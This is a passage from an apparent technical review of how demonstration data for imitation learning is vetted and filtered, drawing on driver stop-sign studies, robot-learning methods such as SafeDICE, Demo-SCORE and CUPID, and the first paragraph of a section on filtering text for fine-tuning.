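The driving recordings give a good reason for vetting, because what drivers said about themselves was a poor guide to what they did. In half of the 411 crossings that Jackson and Arnold examined, the car never fully stopped. Drivers who said they rarely or never rolled through stop signs did so just as often as those who admitted to it, and those who considered rolling stops very risky were more likely to make them. A developer who chose demonstrators by interviewing them about safety would not have found drivers who stopped more reliably, and might have done worse than by choosing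 at random.

Vetting can miss bad episodes. If 2% of a source's episodes are bad and reviewers catch nine in ten of them, about 0.2% of the accepted episodes are still bad. If the reviewers have the same bad habit as the demonstrators, they may catch none of the episodes that show it.

A label for a whole episode can also be misleading about its parts. Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025), in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, treat every moment of a successful simulated run as safe, meaning that the car could still reach its target from there. A failed run may also contain safe moments, since a car that crashes on the last bend may have driven the earlier ones safely. They therefore leave a moment from a failed run out of the unsafe examples if it lies among similar moments from successful runs. Their definition of safety suits a racetrack,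 where the aim is to finish. But a surgeon or a system administrator can succeed after taking a serious risk, so reviewers of that kind of work need to judge the conduct as well as the outcome.

### How many examples, and of what

Wang and colleagues could pick out an expert's runs from about ten examples, but showing that a source rarely does harm takes far more. If reviewers check $n$ randomly chosen episodes and find nothing wrong, the highest rate of harm $h$ that remains plausible at the usual 95% level satisfies

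$$(1-h)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so } h \approx \frac{3}{n} \text{ for large } n$$

A source that does harm about a quarter of the time could still produce ten clean episodes in a row. To support a claim that a source does harm less than 0.1% of the time, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 episodes and find no bad ones, assuming they never miss one.

The examples also have to cover the situations in which the trained system will work, because the same person behaves differently in different situations. The Federal Highway Administration's *Evaluating the Relationship Between the Driver and the Roadway* (2024) uses the same volunteer recordings but covers many more rural junctions. At junctions where every approach has a stop sign, the odds that a driver would stop or nearly stop were 7.6 times as high when there was a car on an opposing approach. Trusted examples recorded on empty roads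 would therefore contain much less stopping than examples recorded in traffic, even from the same drivers.

Gaps in coverage are especially harmful when a run's score is the product of the scores for its steps. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, start from a family of methods that score runs this way, using the estimated probability that each step belongs with the demonstrations. If each of 200 steps scores 0.99, the product is only 0.13. If one of them scores 0.05 instead, the product falls below 0.01. One unfamiliar moment can therefore give a whole run a very low score, even if the system gets into an odd position and then skilfully gets out of it. Papadopoulos and Vouros respond by judging each step by where it leads, so that actions that return the system to familiar states earn credit. A data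 filter can get some of the same benefit if the trusted set includes recoveries, which developers may have to stage.

### What a filter does to different flaws

Carey's $k$ expresses a demonstrator's hidden failings as an average loss, but two demonstrators with the same average can have very different flaws, and the filter doesn't treat all flaws alike.

People make plain errors, such as dropping things, misreading instructions or pressing the wrong key. These errors vary, so an error in the pool usually looks unlike most of the trusted set, and a similarity filter tends to remove it. But an error inside the trusted set can let in similar ones, especially under a nearest-neighbour filter.

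If most trusted demonstrators share a bad habit, the filter can't detect that it is wrong. At best the filter preserves the habit, and at worst it amplifies it by discarding episodes from the minority who behaved correctly.

Some expert runs depend on skill the learner can't copy. A racing driver may safely pass within ten centimetres of a wall, but a learner whose steering wanders by twenty centimetres will hit it. The similarity score depends only on the recording, not on the learner's ability, so the filter keeps these runs. A filter that selects for whatever distinguishes the expert from everyone else may favour them, since the hardest manoeuvres are often the most distinctive.

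Cao and colleagues point out that ordinary cloning makes this worse because it penalises an error towards the wall no more than an equal error away from it. They add a penalty for actions likely to take the car out of its safe region, which kept the car within its limits more reliably in simulation. Developers can also test what the learner can manage. Demo-SCORE, a method for robots, runs a trained policy and uses its successes and failures to judge the demonstrations. Another option is to ask demonstrators to leave a wider margin.

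Trusted examples can mislead the learner when the expert acted on information the learner lacks. In the racing study, the expert knows the car's full state, while the learner may have only camera images. The same problem can arise at stop signs. Jackson and Arnold found that drivers who stop completely do most of their looking around after they stop, while those who roll through look as they approach. Suppose the training data records the car's speed and the view ahead, but not where the driver looked. Rolling through after a careful look then appears identical to rolling through without looking. The filter keeps both, and the learner learns to roll through without looking.

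The same thing can happen with text. A doctor who has read a patient's chart can answer a question confidently, and a model trained on that answer without the chart learns to sound confident about things it can't know. The fix is to give demonstrators only the information the learner will have, or to record everything they rely on.

### When the correct behaviour is the outlier

Common habits can make the filter work against its purpose. The Federal Highway Administration examined 111 ordinary approaches to rural stop signs, at junctions where crashes or near-crashes had also occurred. Drivers stopped fully in 25% of them. In 44% they made a rolling stop, braking clearly to below about 5 mph without stopping. In the other 32% (the figures are rounded) they passed the sign at more than about 5 mph. The law requires a full stop, so the correct behaviour was the least common of the three.

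Suppose a developer trusts these drivers and uses their recordings to filter a pool of 1,000 approaches with the same mix, about 250 of them full stops. The result depends on the rule:

- A likelihood filter that scores approaches by type gives full stops the lowest score. If it rejects the least likely quarter of the pool, it rejects every full stop, and the remaining data contains no lawful driving at all.
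- A nearest-neighbour filter finds a close match in the trusted set for all three types. It keeps everything, so the share of full stops stays at 25%.
- The ratio rule compares how common each type is among the trusted drivers and in the pool. The shares match, so it also keeps everything.

A more detailed representation could change the first result. Full stops all have the same minimum speed, zero, while the other approaches have many different minimum speeds. A filter that estimates how often each exact speed occurs might therefore score full stops as the most typical behaviour. Whether the filter removes or favours lawful drivers can thus depend on a design choice made without considering stop signs.

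Even without a filter, training can amplify the demonstrators' habit of rolling through stop signs. Rolling through was their most common type of action, though they did it less than half the time, so a policy that always takes the most common type of action would do it at every stop sign.

Reviewers can solve the problem by vetting examples against the written rule. If they admit only full stops to the trusted set, the similarity filter will favour the 250 correct approaches. They have to decide that the written rule should take priority over custom, and reasonable people may hesitate to do so. Drivers failed to stop in 42% of crashes and near-crashes, compared with 32% of ordinary approaches, but there were only 19 such events and the difference was not statistically significant.

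The US road-safety regulator sided with the rule. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes a "rolling stop" function that let Teslas pass through some junctions at up to 5.6 mph when no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists were nearby. Tesla knew of no collisions caused by the function, but after two meetings with the regulator it agreed to disable it in a recall covering 53,822 vehicles. According to the report, the function was designed intentionally, so the software didn't learn it from drivers, but the regulator would presumably object to a learned rolling stop too.

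### Can an imitator do better than its models?

A filter can only choose among episodes that already exist. According to the ceiling argument, a filtered imitator therefore can't exceed its models. This is right about the best episode in the pool but wrong about the average. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, work out how much the average can improve. Suppose a source's runs have an average reward of $\bar R$, and an imitator reproduces them in their original proportions except for a rejected set $B$, which it never produces. The average then changes by

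$$\frac{\sum_{\tau \in B} P(\tau)\,\bigl(\bar R - R(\tau)\bigr)}{1 - P(B)}$$

where $P(\tau)$ is the probability of run $\tau$ under the source, $R(\tau)$ is its reward and $P(B)$ is the total probability of the rejected runs. If 20% of runs score 0 and the rest score 10, rejecting the failures raises the average from 8 to 10. No further filtering can raise it above 10.

Rejecting runs is guaranteed to improve the average only if the rejected runs are worse than average. Hoang and colleagues ensure this by rejecting runs that have below-average reward and break a safety limit. A similarity filter measures neither reward nor safety, so it improves the average only if unusual runs tend to be worse than average. In the stop-sign example, suppose a full stop scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Rejecting the full stops then lowers the average from 0.25 to 0.

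There is a reply to the ceiling argument that doesn't involve rejecting anything. If several demonstrators make independent errors, a learner can average them out and do better than any of them. Suppose each demonstrator's steering differs from the ideal by a shared bias $b$ plus an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$. A learner that takes the average of $n$ demonstrators has an expected squared error of

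$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

If all demonstrators share a bias of 1 degree and each also makes independent errors of typically 2 degrees, one demonstrator has an expected squared error of 5. Averaging sixteen demonstrators reduces it to 1.25, but averaging more cannot reduce it below 1, because the shared bias remains.

Discrete choices work in a similar way. If eleven demonstrators choose independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time. If each is right only 25% of the time, as with full stops, the majority is right about 3% of the time, and adding demonstrators makes the learner wrong more often.

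Averaging can also fail when there are two good answers. If half the demonstrators steer left around a tree and half steer right, a policy that averages their steering drives into it. A policy that makes each choice as often as the demonstrators did avoids the tree, but it also repeats their errors as often as they made them, so it loses the benefit of averaging.

*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) describes several methods that try to outperform the best demonstration. T-REX learns a reward function from runs that someone has ranked from worse to better, then uses reinforcement learning to look for behaviour that scores higher still. D-REX needs no human rankings because it adds noise to an imitator's actions to produce runs of varying quality. These methods can outperform the best demonstration because they extrapolate from a trend in the examples, but they lose the protection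 of staying close to trusted behaviour, so an error in the learned reward can do more damage.

Hoang and colleagues take an intermediate route, with a system that imitates its good runs, avoids its bad ones, then produces new runs and repeats the process, using a reward threshold that changes as it learns. On all six simulated tasks they tried, it did better than established methods for learning under safety limits. The new runs let it go beyond its starting material, but it needs a reliable judge to label them.

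### Learning from labelled bad examples

Good examples of safe behaviour are sometimes harder to collect than examples of failure. Crash recordings and user complaints accumulate without anyone asking for them. Jang, Kim and colleagues, in *SafeDICE* (2023), start with a few labelled bad runs and a large unlabelled pool of good and bad ones, and try to recover the good behaviour by subtraction. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the pool is bad, then the frequency of any combination of state and action satisfies

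$$d_{\text{good}} = \frac{d_{\text{pool}} - \alpha\, d_{\text{bad}}}{1-\alpha}$$

The fraction $\alpha$ is unknown, but the data limits it. If bad runs spend 10% of their time in some state and the pool spends only 4%, then at most 40% of the pool can be bad. SafeDICE finds the state-action pair that gives the lowest limit and uses that limit as its estimate of $\alpha$. The estimate is exact if good runs never produce that pair, and slightly too high if they occasionally do. A policy then clones the pool with weights that favour the recovered good behaviour, so the method is a soft filter on individual time steps.

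Jang and colleagues tested it on simulated tasks, three of which appear below. Cost measures how much a run breaks a safety limit, such as a maximum joint speed.

| Task | Labelled bad runs | Unlabelled runs | Runs breaking the limit: plain cloning | Runs breaking the limit: SafeDICE | Average cost: SafeDICE | Average cost: good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 80 | 5,000 | 48% | 34% | 155 | 72 |
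| Walker | 10 | 2,000 | 22% | 0% | 69 | 56 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 2,000 | 38% | 24% | 148 | 97 |

The walking robot's result is impressive for ten labelled runs, and the robot kept its full task performance. In all three tasks, SafeDICE was safer than a clone of the whole pool but less safe than the good demonstrations hidden in it, as we would expect from the ceiling argument.

The results are weaker for Cartpole, a task that involves swinging up a pole and balancing it on a moving cart. The worst tenth of runs had an average cost of 404, no better than plain cloning's 393. Jang and colleagues explain that some starting positions make a violation unavoidable. But most of the violations were avoidable with better information, since a comparison method with access to the true rewards and costs broke the limit in only 6% of runs and reduced the worst-tenth cost to 184.

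SafeMIL tackles the same problem by comparing groups of runs. It draws one group from the labelled bad runs and another from the pool, and trains a cost function to give the bad group a higher total cost. A single run from the pool may well be bad too, but a large group almost certainly contains a good one. If half the pool is good, a group of eight has a 99.6% chance of including at least one good run. This helps only if the bad runs are about equally bad, since one terrible run in the pool's group could outweigh several good ones. The method then trains a policy to imitate the runs in the pool, giving less weight to those with a high estimated cost.

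With 50 bad runs and 200 unlabelled ones, SafeMIL was safer than SafeDICE and the other methods on four of six simulated tasks. It was competitive on the other two, though an adapted version of T-REX was safer on one of them, in which a robot moves around a circle. Larger groups made SafeMIL safer up to a point. Weighting single moments worked about as well as weighting whole runs on the two tasks where Burnwal and colleagues compared them.

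Bad examples can correct a shared habit that good examples would only reinforce. If someone labels a few dozen rolling stops as bad, subtracting that behaviour from the pool leaves the full stops, even though they are a minority. But someone has to recognise the habit as bad first. In the SafeDICE experiments, the labelled bad runs came from the same policy as the bad runs in the pool, so the labels covered exactly the kind of harm the pool contained. A developer with only ten recordings of speeding, however, would learn little from them about running red lights.

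Training a learner only to avoid bad examples isn't enough either. Hoang and colleagues prove that such a learner may end up no better at its task than the policy it started from, because many useless policies also avoid the bad examples. SafeDICE and SafeMIL address this by also imitating what is left of the pool.

### Checks in practice

Having several demonstrators is useful only to the extent that their errors are independent. People who had the same trainer, follow the same quota or copy the same guide may be little better than one demonstrator. It helps to choose people with different training and incentives, and to pay them for care as well as speed.

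Comparing demonstrators with each other is an easy way to find problems. In the stop-sign data, two approaches picked at random would be of the same type only about 35% of the time, which should prompt someone to look up the rule. Developers can also score each demonstrator's episodes against everyone else's. They should read the outliers before discarding any, since these may come from the only person doing the job properly. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement because demonstrators may all make the same mistake. If 98% of drivers had rolled through, this check would not have revealed the problem, and developers would have needed a written standard or an outside reviewer to find it.

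Audits need repeating because standards and reviewers change. Former Tesla labellers told Reuters that turnover was high and that priorities shifted on orders from above, with new projects often following a news report or social media post. Two clips graded a year apart under those conditions may have met different standards. Developers can check for this by slipping known bad episodes and previously graded ones into the reviewers' work, to see how many faults they miss and whether their grades have drifted. The rules can also change. Tesla introduced its rolling-stop function in October 2020 and agreed to disable it fifteen months later, so a trusted set vetted in between might have needed vetting again.

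## Scoring and filtering robot demonstrations

After choosing a trusted set, developers must still decide what counts as close to it. Robotics researchers began by scoring demonstrations on how closely they resemble the trusted set, and have since moved towards scores that estimate how each demonstration affects the trained policy. Most of these newer scores are based only on how often the robot completes its task, but *DiscoDemo* also measures how hard the robot hits things.

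### Retrieving what lies near a few expert examples

Du and colleagues gave a robot ten expert demonstrations of a task and a much larger pool of unlabelled recordings. For one simulated task, the pool held 400 runs in which people steered a robot arm holding a drinks can. They put the can in the right bin in half the runs and threw it out at random in the rest.

Their method, Behavior Retrieval, first trains a variational autoencoder on the pool. This is a pair of neural networks. One compresses a state $s$ and action $a$ into a short list of numbers $z$, and the other reconstructs the state and action from that list. Training maximises

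$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid s,a)}[\log p(s,a \mid z)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid s,a)\,\|\,p(z))$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second term keeps the lists close to a simple standard distribution $p(z)$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. Du and colleagues then appended the action itself to the list, which helped separate different behaviours.

Each moment $x$ in the pool gets a score based on its distance to the nearest moment $y$ in the trusted set $T$:

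$$m(x) = \max_{y \in T} \left(-\lVert z_x - z_y \rVert\right)$$

The filter keeps $x$ if

$$\frac{m(x) - m_{\min}}{m_{\max} - m_{\min}} > \delta$$

where $m_{\min}$ and $m_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in the pool. The policy then clones the kept moments and the expert demonstrations in equal amounts.

The formula sets the cut-off a fraction $\delta$ of the way up the range of scores, although Du and colleagues describe the filter as keeping the top $1-\delta$ of the pool. If scores run from −10 to 0 and $\delta$ is 0.75, the filter keeps everything above −2.5, which could be 5% of the pool or 90% of it. Adding one recording that scores −40 would lower the cut-off to −10 and let in nearly everything else.

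Across three simulated tasks, each tried with camera images and with exact positions, the resulting policies succeeded 72% of the time on average. Policies trained on the whole pool and then fine-tuned succeeded 36% of the time. The success rate was highest with $\delta$ near 0.75. It fell slowly with looser cut-offs and sharply with tighter ones, because a very strict filter leaves little beyond the ten demonstrations. Du and colleagues didn't compare their filter with random selection.

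Scoring single moments lets the filter keep useful parts of failed runs. In another task, the robot had to fit a square nut onto one of two pegs, and half the runs in the pool used the wrong peg. The filter gave the grasping phase of those runs high scores, because the robot has to grasp the nut whichever peg it uses, and the scores dropped once the arm headed for the wrong peg. Keeping parts of failed runs is efficient for teaching a skill but riskier for safety, because the filter can remove a throw from the training data while keeping the wind-up that leads to it.

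### Training a classifier to recognise the trusted source

A distance measure weights every number in the embedding equally, whereas a classifier can learn which numbers distinguish the trusted source from all others. Some researchers call such a classifier a behaviour discriminator, and Wang and colleagues used one in their cube experiments.

In the ideal case, a classifier also provides the guarantee that a plain likelihood threshold lacks. Suppose it trains on equal numbers of episodes from the trusted distribution $D$ and the pool's distribution $p$, and learns perfectly. Its output is then the probability that an episode $x$ came from the trusted source:

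$$f(x) = \frac{D(x)}{D(x) + p(x)}$$

Keeping $x$ when $f(x) \ge 1/(1+c)$ is equivalent to applying the hard ratio filter, which keeps $x$ when $p(x) \le c\,D(x)$, so the filter's limit on harm in the accepted data also applies here. A cut-off of one third corresponds to $c = 2$.

With a cut-off of one half, developers also don't need to know how much of the pool is good. If part of the pool comes from the trusted source and the rest from other people, this cut-off keeps the episodes that the trusted source produces at least as often as the others do, whatever the trusted source's share of the pool.

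Real classifiers fall short of this ideal. Ten examples are too few to estimate a distribution over whole episodes, and averaging the scores of single moments, as Wang and colleagues did, loses the guarantee. A classifier will also use any difference between the trusted runs and the others, so if the trusted runs happen to come from a brighter room, it may learn to detect brightness.

### Learning from the robot's own attempts

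In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) aimed to remove demonstrations that a robot can't copy reliably, such as those that lift a spoon by the edge of its bowl, where it easily slips from the robot's grip. Every demonstration they used completed its task, so discarding failures would have removed none of them.

Their method, Demo-SCORE, uses the robot's own attempts to find out which techniques it can copy:

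1. Clone all the demonstrations.
2. Run several checkpoints, meaning versions of the policy saved at different points in training, and record which attempts succeed.
3. For each checkpoint except the last, train a small classifier to predict from the robot's state at a single moment whether the attempt succeeded.
4. Choose the classifier that best predicts the last checkpoint's results.
5. Score the demonstrations with it, drop the low scorers and train again.

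If $g(s)$ is the classifier's estimated probability of success in state $s$, a demonstration $\tau$ with $T$ steps scores

$$\bar g(\tau) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g(s_t)$$

The filter keeps a demonstration $\tau$ if its score $\bar g(\tau)$ is greater than $\gamma$, the average of $g$ over all the states in the attempts used to train the classifier. The cut-off therefore depends on how good the policy already is. Suppose $g$ averages 0.9 in successful attempts and 0.2 in failed ones. If half the states come from successes, $\gamma$ is 0.55, and a demonstration scoring 0.7 is kept. If nine tenths do, $\gamma$ is 0.83, and the same demonstration is rejected.

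Chen and colleagues tested this on a simulated task of placing a square nut on a peg, with six mixtures of 200 to 600 demonstrations. The filter removed 16% to 67% of each mixture and raised the average success rate from 79.9% to 94.4%. Without the check against the last checkpoint, the success rate was only 88.5%, because the classifier overfitted to one version of the policy. On four real tasks with 40 to 120 demonstrations each, success rates rose by 15 to 40 percentage points. The main comparisons didn't include removing demonstrations at random.

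Demo-SCORE still relies on resemblance, but it uses the robot's own successes as the trusted set and its failures as the examples to avoid. This is a weakness for safety because "trusted" now means only that the robot completed the task. The classifier also receives only the state of the robot's body, so it cannot distinguish a motion that passes close to a bystander's head from the same motion in an empty room.

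### Tracing success back to individual demonstrations

A demonstration can resemble failed attempts without having caused them. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) use influence functions to estimate each demonstration's causal effect. They first work out which demonstrations made the robot's actions more likely, then credit or blame those demonstrations according to how each attempt ended.

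For one recorded moment $(s,a)$ and one moment $(s',a')$ from the robot's own attempts, the influence is

$$I\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big) = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid s')^{\top}\, G^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(s,a;\theta)$$

where $\ell$ is the cloning loss on that recorded moment and $G$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss. Without $G$, this is the comparison of gradients used to select text. A positive value means that giving the recorded moment more weight would make the robot's action more likely. The score of a demonstration $\xi$ is then

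$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a') \in \tau}\ \sum_{(s,a) \in \xi} I\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is an attempt by the current policy, $H$ is its length, and $R(\tau)$ is 1 for success and −1 for failure. A demonstration that made the actions in failed attempts more likely gets a negative score and is among the first removed.

CUPID can work even when the original policy fails every attempt. In one test, a real robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations showed the bin being slid, and one third showed it being picked up and moved. Agia and colleagues then altered the bin's weight distribution so that sliding became unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed, so Demo-SCORE had no successes to learn from. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and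 the retrained policies succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials.

In another test, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, and was supposed to pull vertically if a second book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls were more common in front of a white background, so the robot often pulled horizontally when the background was white, and the upper book fell. Rebalancing the data raised success from 44% to 84%. Demo-SCORE seems to have attributed the failures to the stacked book, which appeared in the failed attempts but hadn't caused them.

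Agia and colleagues also found that intuitive measures of quality can do worse than choosing demonstrations at random. One such measure, DemInf, gives high scores to demonstrations whose actions are varied across the dataset but predictable from the situation. On a standard set of simulated tasks, filtering with DemInf kept the demonstrations that people had rated most highly, yet policies trained on CUPID's selections did as well or better. In the recycling-bin test, DemInf gave low scores to the more variable pick-and-move runs, and the policy went on sliding. This is a concern for safety filters too, because careful behaviour often takes extra steps and varies with the situation, which can make it look messy.

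Computing CUPID's scores takes about as much computation as training the policy, and the robot has to make 25 to 100 attempts before the ranking stabilizes. The benefit depends on the task. In a simulated task where two arms pass an object between them, training on fewer than a third of the 300 demonstrations gave better results than training on all of them. In the square-nut task, removing almost any demonstration made the results worse.

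### Why the closest match can beat the average

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, bring back a trusted set and combine it with influence. They compute the direction in which each recorded moment pushes the policy's parameters,

$$g(s,a) = \frac{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\rVert}$$

and score the moment by its best match in the trusted set $V$:

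$$\text{score}(s,a) = \max_{(s',a') \in V} g(s',a')^{\top} g(s,a)$$

They then average these scores over each run and keep the runs with the highest averages.

Earlier influence methods averaged scores over the trusted set, which dilutes rare but important skills. Suppose a trusted set has 100 moments, five of which show the gripper closing on an object. A good gripping moment from the pool might score 0.9 against those five and zero against the other 95, for an average of 0.045. A generic moment that scores 0.1 against everything averages 0.1 and ranks higher. Taking the maximum instead gives 0.9 and 0.1, so the gripping moment ranks first. But the maximum is as vulnerable to a single bad trusted example as any nearest-neighbour filter.

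Averaging over the run is also meant to keep the selected data balanced. When Lee and colleagues selected single moments, they got too many grasps and too few of the movements leading up to them.

In a simulated can-sorting task, the pool held 100 successful and 100 failed runs, and ten other successful runs formed the trusted set. Policies trained on the higher-scoring half of the pool succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best rival method based on features such as images and motion. For a real robot grasping a banana, with 60 successful and 40 failed runs in the pool, the success rates were 86.7% and 56.7%. Lee and colleagues report these gains as "up to 23.2%" and "30.0%"; both figures are percentage points.

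Influence may not fully explain why Lee and colleagues' method did better. The rival methods selected single moments while theirs selected whole runs, so the methods differed in more than how they scored the data. In the can task, they also left the approach to the can out of their own method's trusted examples, because successes and failures shared it. They kept it in for the rival methods, which did poorly without it. This gave their method extra information about which part of the task mattered. They also didn't test random removal.

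The same scoring method can also use bad examples. For a cabinet-opening task, Lee and colleagues had no separate trusted set, so they ran the policy 20 times and got 5 successes and 15 failures. They scored the 150 demonstrations against both groups and subtracted the failure score from the success score, weighting each score by the size of its group. Training on the top 100 demonstrations gave a better policy than training on all 150. A safety team could use recordings of collisions as the bad examples.

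### Scores that need no trusted set

Some researchers avoid choosing trusted examples by measuring how smoothly the robot moves. Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, justify this by splitting the squared-error version of the cloning loss into two parts:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_s\lVert \pi_\theta(s) - \mu(s)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_s[\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathrm{Var}(a \mid s)]$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the average action that demonstrators took in state $s$. Training can shrink only the first part. The second part measures how much the demonstrators' actions vary in the same state. Removing jittery runs reduces it but leaves less data. Legitimate variety also increases the second part, so two equally good routes around an obstacle raise it just as a shaky hand does.

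Their framework, RINSE, has two measures. Spectral arc length breaks the robot's speed over time into frequencies $f_k$, takes the logarithm $L_k$ of the strength of each, and measures the length of the resulting curve:

$$\mathrm{SAL} = -\sum_k \sqrt{(f_k - f_{k-1})^2 + (L_k - L_{k-1})^2}$$

Scores closer to zero indicate smoother movement. The second measure, trajectory-envelope distance, is how far the path of the robot's hand departs from a simple smooth curve fitted to that path. The measure treats the moments around gripping and releasing separately, since they are bound to be abrupt.

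Kulkarni and colleagues compared their filter with random removal. A real robot trained on 200 demonstrations of pushing a block succeeded in 68% of 25 trials. Training on random halves of the data gave 59% on average, while training on the smoothest half gave 88% when smoothness was measured by envelope distance and 84% when it was measured by arc length. In a pick-and-place task with 80 demonstrations, the smoothest half by envelope distance only matched the full set at 76%, but random halves fell to 55%. The ranking therefore contained useful information in both tasks.

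Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, use an even simpler score. They take the position of the robot's hand in three dimensions, compute the strength $|X_d(\omega)|^2$ of each frequency $\omega$ in each dimension $d$, and add everything up:

$$W = \sum_{\omega}\sum_{d=1}^{3} |X_d(\omega)|^2$$

They treat a low total as a sign of smooth, skilled movement. Across eight simulated test conditions, removing the half of the demonstrations with the highest totals raised average success from 58% to 74%. They also asked five older adults at a retirement facility to teach a robot to open a microwave. After the filter removed 40% of each person's 15 to 20 demonstrations, average success rose from 15% to 38%.

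However, the formula doesn't measure smoothness. By a standard result called Parseval's theorem, adding up the strengths of all frequencies gives the same answer, apart from a scaling factor, as adding up the squared positions over time:

$$\sum_{\omega} |X_d(\omega)|^2 = T\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_d(t)^2$$

Shuffling a run's moments into random order would leave $W$ unchanged. As written, $W$ depends on how long the run lasts and how far the hand is from the coordinate origin. Unskilled people usually take longer, so the filter may work mainly by favouring short runs. If so, it would penalise a demonstrator who slows down near a person.

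Even an accurate smoothness score is little help in judging whether a run was dangerous. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth run can still be a poor one. An arm can also move smoothly through the space where someone is standing.

### Comparing the scores with random removal

Removing data can change a policy even when the data is picked arbitrarily, so a filter needs to beat a random subset of the same size. Zhu and colleagues compared several scores this way on three real tasks. They trained each policy on 10 real runs and 600 of 1,200 simulated demonstrations, then tested it in 40 attempts per task. The average success rate was 73.3% when CUPID selected the 600 demonstrations and 25.8% when they were selected at random, which was the same as using all 1,200.

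They also ranked demonstrations by how closely their states resembled those in the successful real runs, which is nearly the same as filtering by similarity to a trusted set. This gave an average success rate of only 38.3%, and the whole advantage over random selection came from one task, where success was 60% against 12.5%. In the other two tasks, similarity scored slightly below random selection (5% against 7.5%, and 50% against 57.5%), though differences this small could be chance.

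Zhu and colleagues' own method, TUCO, did best at 85.8%. It starts from influence scores like CUPID's but records each demonstration's effect on every successful run separately. It then selects demonstrations one at a time, favouring those that support runs the earlier choices affected little. In simulation, this beat ranking by influence alone by an average of only 2.1 percentage points.

| Study | Demonstrations in the pool | Share removed | Success with the filter | Success without it | Random subset of the same size |
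|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 400 to 1,200, three simulated tasks | varied with the cut-off | 72% | 36% (whole pool, then fine-tuning) | not tested |
| Chen and colleagues | 200 to 600, square nut | 16–67% | 94.4% | 79.9% | not tested |
| Agia and colleagues | 120 to 160, real bookshelf | half | 84% | 44% | included as a baseline |
| Lee and colleagues | 100, real banana | 40% | 86.7% | 56.7% (best rival filter) | not tested |
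| Kulkarni and colleagues | 200, real block | half | 88% | 68% | 59% |
| Sojib and colleagues | about 300 per dataset, simulated | half | 74% | 58% | not tested for success |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1,200 per task, three real tasks | half | 85.8% | 25.8% | 25.8% |

Results for CUPID differ between studies. In Sojib and colleagues' simulated tests, it averaged 53% success, below the 58% for unfiltered data. This may be partly because they removed half the data in every test, including the square-nut task, where Agia and colleagues had found that removing almost any data hurts performance. Sojib and colleagues used random removal only to compare the human-rated quality of the remaining data, so they didn't measure how much removing a random half would have lowered success. Sojib's and Zhu's teams each tested a new method of their own, and in both comparisons that method did best on average.

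### From task success to harm

These success rates don't measure how gently the robot worked, but *DiscoDemo* provides some evidence on this. It used reinforcement learning to generate many successful demonstrations in simulation, then applied a safety filter before training a policy on them. The filter rejects a run if unintended contact force exceeds 50 newtons at any moment or stays above 20 newtons for 150 milliseconds. For peg-insertion tasks, it also limits how hard the peg presses on the board. A separate check covers how far the robot pushes the bowl or board out of place.

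These checks rejected 69% of 11,428 successful runs of placing a banana in a bowl and 76% of 11,371 successful peg insertions. The runs came from reinforcement learning with no penalty for contact, so human demonstrations might pass more often.

The table shows average unintended contact per demonstration, in newton-seconds (force multiplied by time), and how far the bowl or board moved.

| Contact penalty during learning | Safety filter | Banana: contact | Banana: bowl moved | Peg: contact | Peg: board moved |
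|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 21.3 | 1.37 cm | 73.0 | 10.48 cm |
| yes | no | 15.1 | 1.32 cm | 22.9 | 13.13 cm |
| no | yes | 8.1 | 1.06 cm | 3.3 | 2.20 cm |
| yes | yes | 6.8 | 1.04 cm | 1.2 | 5.89 cm |

In the peg task, the filter alone cut contact by about 95%. Adding the penalty reduced contact further but more than doubled the distance the board moved, which is also a measure of harm.

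Some of this improvement was bound to happen, since the filter rejects runs for heavy contact and the test then measures contact. The measurements also describe the demonstrations, not the policy trained on them. *DiscoDemo* applied the same filter to every dataset in its main comparison, so its policy results can't show whether filtering made the robot gentler. SafeDICE counted how often trained policies broke safety limits, though only in simulation and with labelled bad runs.

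The force rule's design is useful for other filters. In a banana-task run, which can last 600 time steps, a 60-newton blow lasting one step would add only 0.1 newtons to the average force. Demo-SCORE and *Quality over Quantity* both average over the run, so they could easily miss such a blow even if their scores registered force. A separate limit on the worst single time step would catch it.

Developers could in principle use CUPID to target harm directly, by setting $R(\tau)$ to −1 for any attempt with a collision and 1 for the rest, then looking for the demonstrations that encouraged collisions. But this only works after the robot has caused some harm. If one attempt in 100 is harmful, 25 attempts have only a 22% chance of including at least one harmful attempt. Simulation makes it practical to run more attempts, and counting milder events, such as contact above 20 newtons, would provide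 more data before anyone gets hurt.

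## Scoring and filtering text for fine-tuning

Roboticists mostly filter demonstrations to remove clumsy ones. In language model fine-tuning, an episode is usually one request and one answer, and even harmless episodes can weaken a model's refusals. For example, a chat model that refuses to help with phishing might start writing phishing emails after a company fine-tunes it on recipes, summaries and homework answers. A filter for harmful content would remove little of this data, so researchers have looked for scores that predict how an example will affect the model. Most of these scores compare the example with answers to harmful requests.

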